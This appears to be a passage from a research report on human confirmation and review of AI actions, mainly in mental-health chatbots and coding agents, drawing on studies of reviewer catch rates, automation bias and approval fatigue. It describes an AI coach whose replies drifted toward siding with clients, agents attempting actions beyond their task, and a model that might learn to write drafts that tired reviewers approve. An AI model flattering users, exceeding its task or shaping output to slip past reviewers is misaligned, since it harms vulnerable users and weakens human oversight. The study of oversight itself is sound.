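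Google's clinic trial of its medical chatbot, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used closer supervision. A physician watched each of 100 conversations live, with instructions to step in if the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress. No physician had to stop a conversation, but with a sample that small, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%. The trial also excluded patients who had come about their mental health. A service that needs a physician to watch every conversation also saves little physician time.

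### Reviewing flagged cases at Grow Therapy

Grow Therapy's coach also answers clients immediately, but clinicians don't have to read most of its replies, even afterwards. Scult and colleagues (September 2026) describe three layers of oversight the company used for 352,649 conversations over ten months.

Psychologists wrote the AI coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, guide clients through trauma or handle a crisis. The company then tests the coach on simulated clients before any real client uses it. One simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking higher doses of a prescribed medicine.

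The software monitors conversations in real time and can interrupt them. For milder concerns, the coach itself checks on the client, for example by asking someone who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home. When the software pauses a conversation because of serious danger, the therapist can read it before deciding whether to lift the pause. She can also turn the coach off for one client or all clients.

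The therapist is therefore confirming that the service may resume, and it stays paused until she does. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening, the client may have no coach until Monday. Scult and colleagues don't report how long clients usually wait.

A pause is hard to justify when the alarm is false. Clinicians who reviewed conversations found that the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. Someone who writes that her heart is pounding and she can't breathe may want help with a panic attack, but the conversation stops. The company changed the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report fewer false alarms afterward and no loss in detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either.

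Clinicians found that error through continuous evaluation, the third layer. It also helped explain why the coach sided with clients against other people. The model carried so much of a client's account from one exchange to the next that its replies gradually came to reflect the client's view, so the company shortened its memory. This problem is a strong reason to review whole conversations. A reviewer approving single replies could easily have missed it, because each reply might have looked kind and reasonable.

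The third layer depends on choosing the right conversations for clinicians to read. Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in the rest. That is useful, but there may be many more unflagged conversations. If the software flags a fraction f of all conversations, the share of poor ones that it flags is

4f ÷ (1 + 3f).

Flagging 10% of conversations would catch about 31% of the poor ones. To catch half, the software would have to flag 20%, and clinicians would read about 70,000 conversations. Scult and colleagues don't report what fraction the software flags. Reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, which lets them estimate how much the software misses but doesn't catch most of it. These figures measure poor quality rather than danger, and reviewers give priority to safety events, so the software may do better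 with emergencies.

No independent researchers have confirmed these results. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research.

### The hours it would take

Scult and colleagues cite a workload of about 29,400 hours, assuming five minutes per conversation, as a reason not to read every conversation. That is full-time work for about 18 clinicians over ten months.

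The work looks more manageable when divided among the therapists. Grow Therapy's network has more than 25,000 clinicians, and over half have at least one client who uses the coach. If 12,500 of them shared the reading equally, each would spend about 14 minutes a month on it. The actual split would be uneven, and someone would have to pay for the time. Even so, the total doesn't rule out having therapists read their own clients' conversations afterwards, and some might find that useful when preparing for the next session.

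Approval before sending is much harder, mainly because of timing. A clinician would have to be free within moments at any hour and understand the conversation well enough to judge each new reply. A company could hire night staff, but they wouldn't know that the sister is the client's main support. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that manual review of every interaction can scale. They suggest that software sort conversations by risk and send the worrying ones to people, which is close to Grow Therapy's design. Illinois's ban on detecting mental states may prevent this.

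### Who answers for a bad reply

A clinician who approves AI output may take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

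A licensed professional could be the person asked to confirm an AI's action, since some state laws hold professionals responsible for the AI they use. Illinois lets a professional use AI only if she "maintains full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Greenberg Traurig's *Behavioral Health Law Ledger* (2026) reports that providers in Colorado also retain full responsibility for care involving AI, and that licensing boards can discipline them for violations.

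A licensed professional often has only limited control over the AI. A therapist whose client uses Grow Therapy's coach can read the conversations and turn the coach off, which is more than many overseers can do. But the company set the length of the model's memory and the threshold that caused panic to be misclassified as a crisis. If the coach had persuaded a client to cut off her sister because its memory was too long, the therapist could have found out only by reading the conversations and fixed the problem only by turning the coach off.

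One reason to hold clinicians responsible anyway is that a therapist who faces no consequences might approve drafts without reading them. Another is that clients need someone they can hold to account. Medicine already has supervisors who answer for other people's work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* gives the example of nurse practitioners and similar staff, who may practise under a written agreement with a physician. But those staff also answer to a medical or nursing board. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so the share of the blame that such staff would bear falls on the clinician or the company.

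Illinois can fine companies as well as individuals, so the clinician doesn't necessarily take all the blame. But the company has no therapy licence to lose, and a therapist worried about hers may reject any draft that sounds unusual or turn the tool off. Although this protects her, her client loses the tool's help between sessions, and regulators are unlikely to notice this loss.

A fairer division of blame would depend on what each party could have changed. Suppose a clinician approves the message congratulating the client about her sister. If the clinician's notes described the sister as the client's main support, and the clinician had ten minutes to read the draft, the mistake is mostly the clinician's. If the company gave the clinician 60 drafts to clear in half an hour and showed only the client's latest message beside each one, the company is mostly to blame.

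## How often the person asked catches a harmful action

A clinician with ten minutes and good notes should notice when a draft praises the therapy client for avoiding her main support. The closest evidence on how often they would comes from primary care, where doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

### Doctors checking AI drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, and doctors missed 66.6% of these on average.

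Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

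Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. So an edit in a company's log is poor evidence that the reviewer checked the substance.

The estimate is rough because it comes from only twenty doctors and four errors. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the figures don't show how many would have missed the same dangers when writing their own replies.

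Clinicians may rely on drafts less in real practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. Errors in unused drafts don't reach patients, so fewer may get through than the simulation implies. But clinicians may ignore drafts because they are unhelpful, and neither finding shows how often clinicians catch errors in the drafts they use.

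The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child are the most relevant to emotional harm because the main fault in each was an omission. The reply about the sister has the same fault. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, note that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Diabetic ketoacidosis has textbook signs, but a clinician who doesn't know what the sister means to the client has nothing similar to look for.

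### Why reviewers miss errors

Fourteen of the 18 drafts in the simulation were sound. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have made the doctors less vigilant, because people pay less attention when problems are rare. If so, doctors could review drafts less carefully as the chatbot improves. At a rate of one harmful draft in 100, a clinician who reviews 30 drafts a day would see a harmful one about every three working days.

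Automation bias can lead even an attentive reviewer to miss an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

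| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The same people rated both sets, so differences in ability between readers can't explain the fall. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The system was simulated, and a real product might be wrong far less often, so these aren't error rates for ordinary practice. According to the review, fluent, confident language may also strengthen the bias, though none of the studies identified had tested this directly. A warm, well-written reply to the therapy client might mislead the person asked to confirm it in this way.

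Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, whether or not any of them contains a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it combines with automation bias and a gradual loss of skill, so that overseeing an AI makes people worse at it. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

The argument about skill goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A therapist who has approved AI drafts for five years may have written few replies of her own. The argument is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is only loosely related to reviewing. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is a different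 task from checking one.

They also describe how poor review could make the AI worse. If a company trains its model on which drafts people approve, a tired clinician's approvals count as positive feedback. The model could then learn to write drafts that are easy to skim and approve, which would make the next clinician more likely to make mistakes.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

Programmers who use coding agents already answer many permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the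 purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These habits are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they say. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate could reflect approval fatigue, or careful users receiving mostly reasonable requests.

Of the practitioners, 76.6% checked more carefully when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. These habits make sense for protecting a computer, but they would do little to stop the 2 a.m. message. Sending it deletes nothing, and the user expects the confirmation request because they have just told the agent to send the message.

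Yan's experiment with a simulated agent tested whether letting people write their own rules would solve the problem of repeated requests. One group decided on every action, a second wrote rules, and a third had an AI model screen the 18 actions first. The model let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Extra actions blocked | Total time per person |
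|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, the share of extra actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Some people were recruited later, for the rules group only. Excluding them gave a similar gap of 25.0 points but left just 16 people in the rules group.

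Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because users approved them when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 extra actions they covered. For private data, "never" would have blocked both extra actions without stopping any part of the assigned task, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When the agent asked those 23 for permission to read private messages, 17 agreed.

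The group with rules was less careful than the group asked to approve every action, even though its members saw far fewer requests. This suggests that the number of requests was not the main cause of careless approval. However, the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to rule out fatigue over weeks of use. People may also feel that they have already taken a precaution by choosing "ask", but Yan's data don't show whether this is why they approved more.

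Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. In Biro's simulation, 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the fewest extra actions. Reviewers may therefore tell a company that the confirmation step works while most errors get through.

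### Reviewers who did better

Human review can remove most serious errors. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 medical notes through three stages. Software transcribed a doctor's dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

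At first, 63.6% of the notes had at least one error that could affect the patient's care. The transcriptionists reduced this to 14.7%, and it was 7.8% after the doctors had signed. O'Kane and colleagues rightly cite the overall fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but the transcriptionists accounted for most of it. They cut the number of serious errors by 91%, from 468 to 41, and the doctors roughly halved what was left, to 21.

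Some doctors seem to have barely read the notes they signed. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks, for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The doctors knew what the notes should say because they had dictated them, just as the 2 a.m. user knows what a message they asked for should say, but this knowledge helps only if the reviewer reads the text.

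Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided which families to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, based on administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers followed the wrong scores.

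Workers often didn't go along with a displayed score that was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After investigation, more than half of the underrated families received services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently found real problems that the score understated.

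They were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 57% of the families who had received the "mandatory" label by mistake and overrode the label for the other 43%. But they overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels, so much of that 43% probably reflects a general willingness to disagree with the tool. The study looked back at past decisions, most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even a correct score was only a prediction.

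| Reviewers | What they could check against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with AI drafts | The patient's message | Caught about a third of faulty drafts |
| Radiologists | The mammogram | Rated 20% to 46% correctly after a wrong suggestion |
| Transcriptionists | The recording | Cut serious errors by 91% |
| Doctors signing notes | Their memory of the dictation | Cut the remaining serious errors by about half |
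| Child-welfare workers | The call and the family's records | Overrode 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels |

All five groups had something to check against, so access to independent information isn't enough. The transcriptionists also had good reason to expect mistakes, because correcting text was their whole job and 96% of the notes reached them with at least one error. And they could settle most doubts by replaying the recording, whereas the doctors with AI drafts had to judge what a good reply would contain.

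De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the child-welfare workers' success partly to their access to the calls and the original records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who had always had a score might do worse, but the study couldn't test this. None of these studies varied the reviewers' advantages one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

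A therapist who reviews drafts for her own client would have some of these advantages, because she has heard the client talk about her sister. A night reviewer who sees only the latest message would have fewer. The 2 a.m. user has no recording to compare the message with, and anger may distort their memory of Alex.

### From harmful action to prevented harm

Even a good reviewer can stop only the actions that reach them in time. The share of harmful actions that a confirmation step prevents is

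share that trigger a request × share of those seen in time × share of those caught.

The catch rate in the simulation with doctors was one third. If 90% of harmful actions trigger a request and someone sees 90% of those requests in time, the confirmation step would prevent about 27% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.27). Both 90% figures are invented.

Of 1,000 harmful actions, 100 never trigger a request for confirmation. Another 90 trigger a request that nobody sees in time. Reviewers see the remaining 810, stop 270 and approve 540, so a person has approved most of the harmful actions that go ahead.

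| Change to the example | Harmful actions prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| The trigger finds 99% instead of 90% | 29.7% |
| Someone sees 99% of requests in time | 29.7% |
| The trigger and the timing are both perfect | 33.3% |
| Reviewers catch half | 40.5% |
| Reviewers catch two thirds | 54.0% |

Under these assumptions, a company would gain more by raising the reviewer's catch rate from a third to a half than by perfecting every step before the review. If the trigger found only 30% of harmful actions, which may well be true for emotional harm, improving the trigger would be more valuable.

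The calculation assumes that an action goes ahead if nobody sees the request in time. If the system holds the action by default, the 90 unseen ones also stay unsent, at least until someone releases them, and the share prevented rises to 36%. This requires no attention from anyone, but it also holds harmless messages.

A catch rate of one third may be too optimistic for the 2 a.m. message. On Twitter, users cancelled or softened only about one in six of the replies that prompted a warning. At that rate, the confirmation step prevents 13.5% of the harm if messages the person hasn't seen are sent anyway, and 22.5% if they stay as drafts.

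### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers alert. Most are proposals, and some have better support than others.

Reviewers could form their own view before they see the AI's. A clinician might read the client's message and note in one line what the reply should do, such as "ask about the sister", before opening the draft. This looks promising because wrong suggestions did so much harm to people's judgments in the mammogram experiment. However, it takes time that the draft was supposed to save, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. It also wouldn't help when the person confirming is the user at 2 a.m. and their own view is the problem.

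Companies could plant known errors among the drafts to measure how many reviewers catch, and give a break or retraining to anyone who misses them. The software would have to keep planted drafts from reaching clients even when a reviewer approved them. Planting errors would also make them more common, which might keep reviewers more alert. But it would be a slow way to judge one person. If a reviewer catches about a third of errors, a company would need to plant about 85 to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. If one draft in 20 contained a planted error, a clinician reading 60 drafts a day would take about 28 working days to see that many. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Planting a cruel message among a user's own drafts to test whether they notice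 it would be indefensible.

Breaks and rotation are sensible for clinicians on long shifts, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of either with people who supervise AI agents. A user can't hand the 2 a.m. message to a colleague. The nearest equivalent is to hold it until morning, so that the user reviews it after some sleep.

Some direct experimental evidence supports better approval screens. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests when they saw more of the relevant facts. Yan's results also support setting rules in advance. "Never send a message to Alex after midnight" would have blocked a message that the user might have approved under "ask me first". Few people are likely to write such a rule unprompted, so the agent could suggest it the morning after a message the user regrets.

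Adding a second reviewer is another option, and the speech-recognition notes are evidence that a second check can remove errors the first one missed. If two people each independently caught a third of harmful drafts, together they would catch about 56%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the same persuasive draft can mislead both. A second check also takes time. Transcriptionists returned half of the notes within about an hour, but doctors then typically took almost a day to sign them, and a distressed client might not be able to wait that long for a reply.

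Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody review an output they would benefit from approving. A company can follow this by not tying a clinician's pay to the number of drafts she approves. A user asked to confirm their own message at 2 a.m. can't meet this condition, because they want the message sent.

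## Whether people are safer as a result

Stopping a harmful message doesn't always leave anyone better off. Suppose a clinician discards a draft message congratulating a therapy client on avoiding her sister. The client never reads it, but she still gets no help unless someone talks to her about her sister. Even with help, she may feel just as lonely a month later. A study can measure whether a reviewer stopped a harmful action, whether the person received help, or whether they fared better, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Twitter's reconsideration prompt, for example, reduced offensive replies but not the number of tweets people later deleted.

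To show that review makes people safer, a study would have to measure how people fared and compare those whose AI had a reviewer with those who used the same AI without one.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it unprompted for another four.

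Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that, among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* gives a fairer comparison for depression. After four weeks, scores on a scale from 0 to 27 had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. Attention and hope may explain part of that difference, and Heinz and colleagues call for future trials to compare Therabot with another active treatment.

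In the Therabot study, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) implies that staff corrected the replies after participants had received them. Participants sent about 260 messages each, or roughly 27,000 in all. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This rate excludes any inappropriate replies that staff missed.

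In the Therabot trial, staff caught harmful replies only after Therabot had sent them, some people in danger received help, and people with Therabot fared better than people without it. But staff monitored all 106 users, so the trial compared a supervised chatbot with no chatbot. It can't show whether anyone would have come to harm without the 15 safety interventions. Therabot also displayed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line when it detected suicidal thoughts, which may have protected some users without any help from staff.

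Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, concluded that no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene at once. He watched the conversations and his judgment is sensible, but the trial did not measure how much difference this oversight made. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that further trials in clinical settings are finishing or about to start, but doesn't mention any plan to vary the oversight.

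Comparing results across studies can't show whether requiring confirmation makes people safer. The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* counts 18 studies that combined a chatbot with some human support and eight in which the chatbot worked alone. The support ranged from clinicians running sessions to teachers supervising a class, and the chatbots and their users also differed. In some pilots, reviewers also had nothing to catch. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a study of a chatbot used in group therapy, therapists could monitor every exchange, but no alert about harmful content went off.

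### Alerts that interrupt a clinician

Hospitals have tested a related arrangement in which software estimates a patient's risk of suicide and warns a clinician, who decides whether to intervene. The findings apply only partly to a confirmation step, where the responsible person decides whether to let an AI act. They are most useful for judging whether a warning has to interrupt people to be effective.

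*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, software used the health record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. The estimate reached the 2% threshold in 596 of 7,732 visits. In 289 of those visits, chosen at random, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. In the other 307, the patient's summary panel showed only a note of elevated risk, and the clinician had to hover over it to see the same window.

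Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive note. A year earlier, before either alert existed, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The passive note therefore had no visible benefit. An AI agent that displays a warning and continues with the task might help just as little.

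Clinicians chose to assess after a pop-up in 121 visits, but they recorded an assessment in only 63 of them. Some may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, but a company that counted clicks would have reported almost twice as many assessments as were recorded.

The trial mainly measured whether patients received the first step of help. Walsh and colleagues also looked for suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies in the 30 days after each visit and found none in either group. This doesn't show that the alerts prevented harm, because patients whose clinicians mostly ignored the note did just as well. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which, if accurate, would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records may have missed attempts treated at other hospitals, but the software's predictions were probably too high for these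 clinics. If so, many of the patients who were assessed didn't need to be.

### Contacting veterans at high risk

The US Veterans Health Administration has used suicide predictions on a much larger scale since 2017. In its REACH VET programme, software ranks patients every month by predicted risk of suicide and flags the top 0.1%. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that about 6,800 patients a month were flagged in 2021. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and offers changes such as a written safety plan for a crisis.

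Software flags patients when they are doing unusually badly, and many would improve without the programme, so a fall in suicide attempts after flagging does not by itself show that the programme works. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, therefore also compared flagged patients with patients just below the cut-off and with those the software would have flagged before the programme began, whom they identified by applying it to old records. The study covered 173,313 patients.

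| Change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before the flag date to the six months after | Before the programme existed | During the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the top 0.1% of risk | Down 7 points | Down 10 points |
| Patients just below the cut-off | Down 3 points | Down 4 points |
| Extra fall in the top 0.1% | 4 points | 6 points |

Recorded attempts in the top group fell by 7 percentage points even when no programme existed. The programme's estimated effect is the remaining 2-point difference between the two columns. Adjusting for age and sex raised it to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). The groups differed little in age and sex, so such a large change suggests the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval implies. Clinicians who pay closer attention may record more attempts, which would hide some of the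 benefit.

McCarthy and colleagues also found evidence that patients received more help. Flagged patients completed slightly more outpatient appointments, and those without a recent safety plan were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions. As the programme matured, the share of flagged patients whom clinicians reached rose from 32% in March 2017 to 61% in December 2018. Clinicians still did not reach the other 39%, so a correct warning to a professional does not always lead to contact with the person in danger.

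The programme has not visibly reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group, with 266,246 observations, for up to two years. They estimated 8% fewer suicides at 24 months (confidence interval from 32% fewer to 24% more) and 25% more at 12 months (from 6% fewer to 67% more). These ranges are too wide to rule out either a useful benefit or some harm. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

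One suggestion is that the programme may work less well for the patients most likely to die, who tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods. That could explain why it reduced attempts without reducing deaths, but nobody has tested it. The study also can't separate the effect of the clinician's review from those of the phone call, the extra appointments and the safety plan.

The software's accuracy also limits the benefit. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide had not been in the flagged group. Saving every flagged patient would therefore have prevented at most 1.9% of the suicides. Only 0.05% of flags preceded a suicide. The software was better at predicting suicide attempts and deaths combined, but its accuracy was still low.

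The other 1,999 flags also marked patients at high risk, so calling them false alarms would be misleading. In the years before the programme, about one in 400 patients in the top group died by suicide within six months, and many others attempted it. A call from a clinician who already treats them could also help patients who would not have died by suicide. A wrong flag does far more harm if it leads to a police visit.

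### School monitoring and unwanted intervention

Schools also use software to look for students at risk of suicide, but the evidence that this makes them safer is much weaker. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times investigation that found almost half of American schoolchildren have school devices that monitor them for signs of suicide risk. Staff at the company Gaggle check what its software flags. Its chief executive told Government Technology that these reviewers read the content in context and decide whether to alert the district's emergency contact. OpenAI's reviewers have a similar role in Trusted Contact.

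Gaggle told Education Week (2021) that it had saved 1,408 lives in one year. It counted reports from school districts, along with flagged content that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. A plan is a serious warning sign, but many people who make one don't go on to kill themselves, and some students would have got help from a friend or parent anyway. The figure therefore measures how often someone found a danger, or at best how often students got help, rather than how many deaths were prevented. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reported that monitoring companies were still basing such claims on internal data.

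Critics describe large numbers of mistaken alerts. The report *GoGuardian*, named after another monitoring company, found that each district using the company's software received thousands of keyword alerts a month. In *Orwell's Classroom*, by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a school administrator recalls that every self-harm alert from the product Bark was a false positive. The project campaigns against surveillance and picked a striking example, so this isn't a typical error rate. *Orwell's Classroom* also notes that Gaggle sells online counselling, which could give the company a reason to flag too many students.

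A human reviewer can help by stopping mistaken alerts. In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 10,890 of a million conversations, of which 900 were serious. If the police visited someone after every flag, about eleven visits in twelve would be unnecessary. Suppose instead that reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and pass on 90% of the serious cases. The police would then make about 1,310 visits, 62% of them to someone in serious danger, but the reviewers would also dismiss 90 people who needed help.

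*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a pilot study in which automated alerts went off for 8% of participants. Staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours and decided, using criteria set in advance, that none required contacting the participant. If the software had contacted people by itself, 8% of participants might have received a worrying and unnecessary call. The pilot had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the staff were right every time.

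An intervention can be frightening even when it is justified. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes how a police officer woke Angel Cholka before dawn in Neosho, Missouri, and asked to check on her 16-year-old, Madi. Cholka hadn't known that school software was tracking what Madi typed. A parent would accept a worse fright to save a child's life, but a false alarm can put a family through the same visit when their child was never in danger. The child may then stop typing anything honest on a school laptop.

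Some students face a greater risk of harm. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) reports that Collins and her coauthors worry that some products flag words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as risk factors. An alert could then reveal a student's sexuality to the school, and perhaps to parents, when the student was only looking for information. Collins and her coauthors also argue that by flagging a student for self-harm, a school may be treating the student as having a disability, which could oblige it to protect the student's privacy and avoid discrimination.

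To judge whether monitoring does more good than harm, schools would need to know more than the number of alerts. They would need to know how often a mistaken alert leads to a police visit, an unwanted hospital stay or a student who stops confiding in adults, and how similar students fare without monitoring.

### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to use the same AI with or without a responsible person confirming its actions. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) describe research on human oversight and crisis response in mental health chatbots as limited. Their study aimed to put a protocol for such oversight and response into practice.

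Recent trials have compared chatbots with alternatives rather than testing whether a confirmation requirement makes people safer. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no chatbot. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared a chatbot with human therapists. Each comparison changes many things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

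A trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot came closer to the right design. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* randomly assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of the product, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. This isolated the effect of the generative AI. A trial of confirmation could isolate the reviewer's effect in the same way, and for a therapy chatbot it would need four groups.

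| Group | What happens to an ordinary reply |
|---|---|
| No review | The client gets it at once |
| Review afterwards | The client gets it at once, and a clinician later corrects it if necessary |
| Approval first | The client waits until a clinician approves, rewrites or discards it |
| Delay only | The client waits equally long, but no clinician reads it |

The trial includes a delay-only group because requiring approval adds both a check and a wait. If clients who wait for approval do worse than clients who get immediate replies, the trial should show whether the wait or the clinician's decisions caused the difference.

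Leaving a group without review is hard to justify if Heinz is right that no generative AI is ready to work alone. The trial could instead give all four groups the same crisis detector, with staff ready to respond, and vary only the review of ordinary replies. An independent board could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. These safeguards would make the trial acceptable to more clinicians, but it would no longer test whether human review helps in a crisis.

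Clinics might also object to never getting the reviewer. A stepped-wedge trial would avoid this, because every clinic starts without the new arrangement and adopts it on a randomly chosen date. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes this design for a suicide-risk model in three US health systems. Randomising clinics instead of clients requires more people, because clients of the same clinic tend to resemble one another. In an ordinary trial that randomised clinics with 50 clients each, a correlation of just 0.02 between clients of the same clinic would roughly double the number of people needed.

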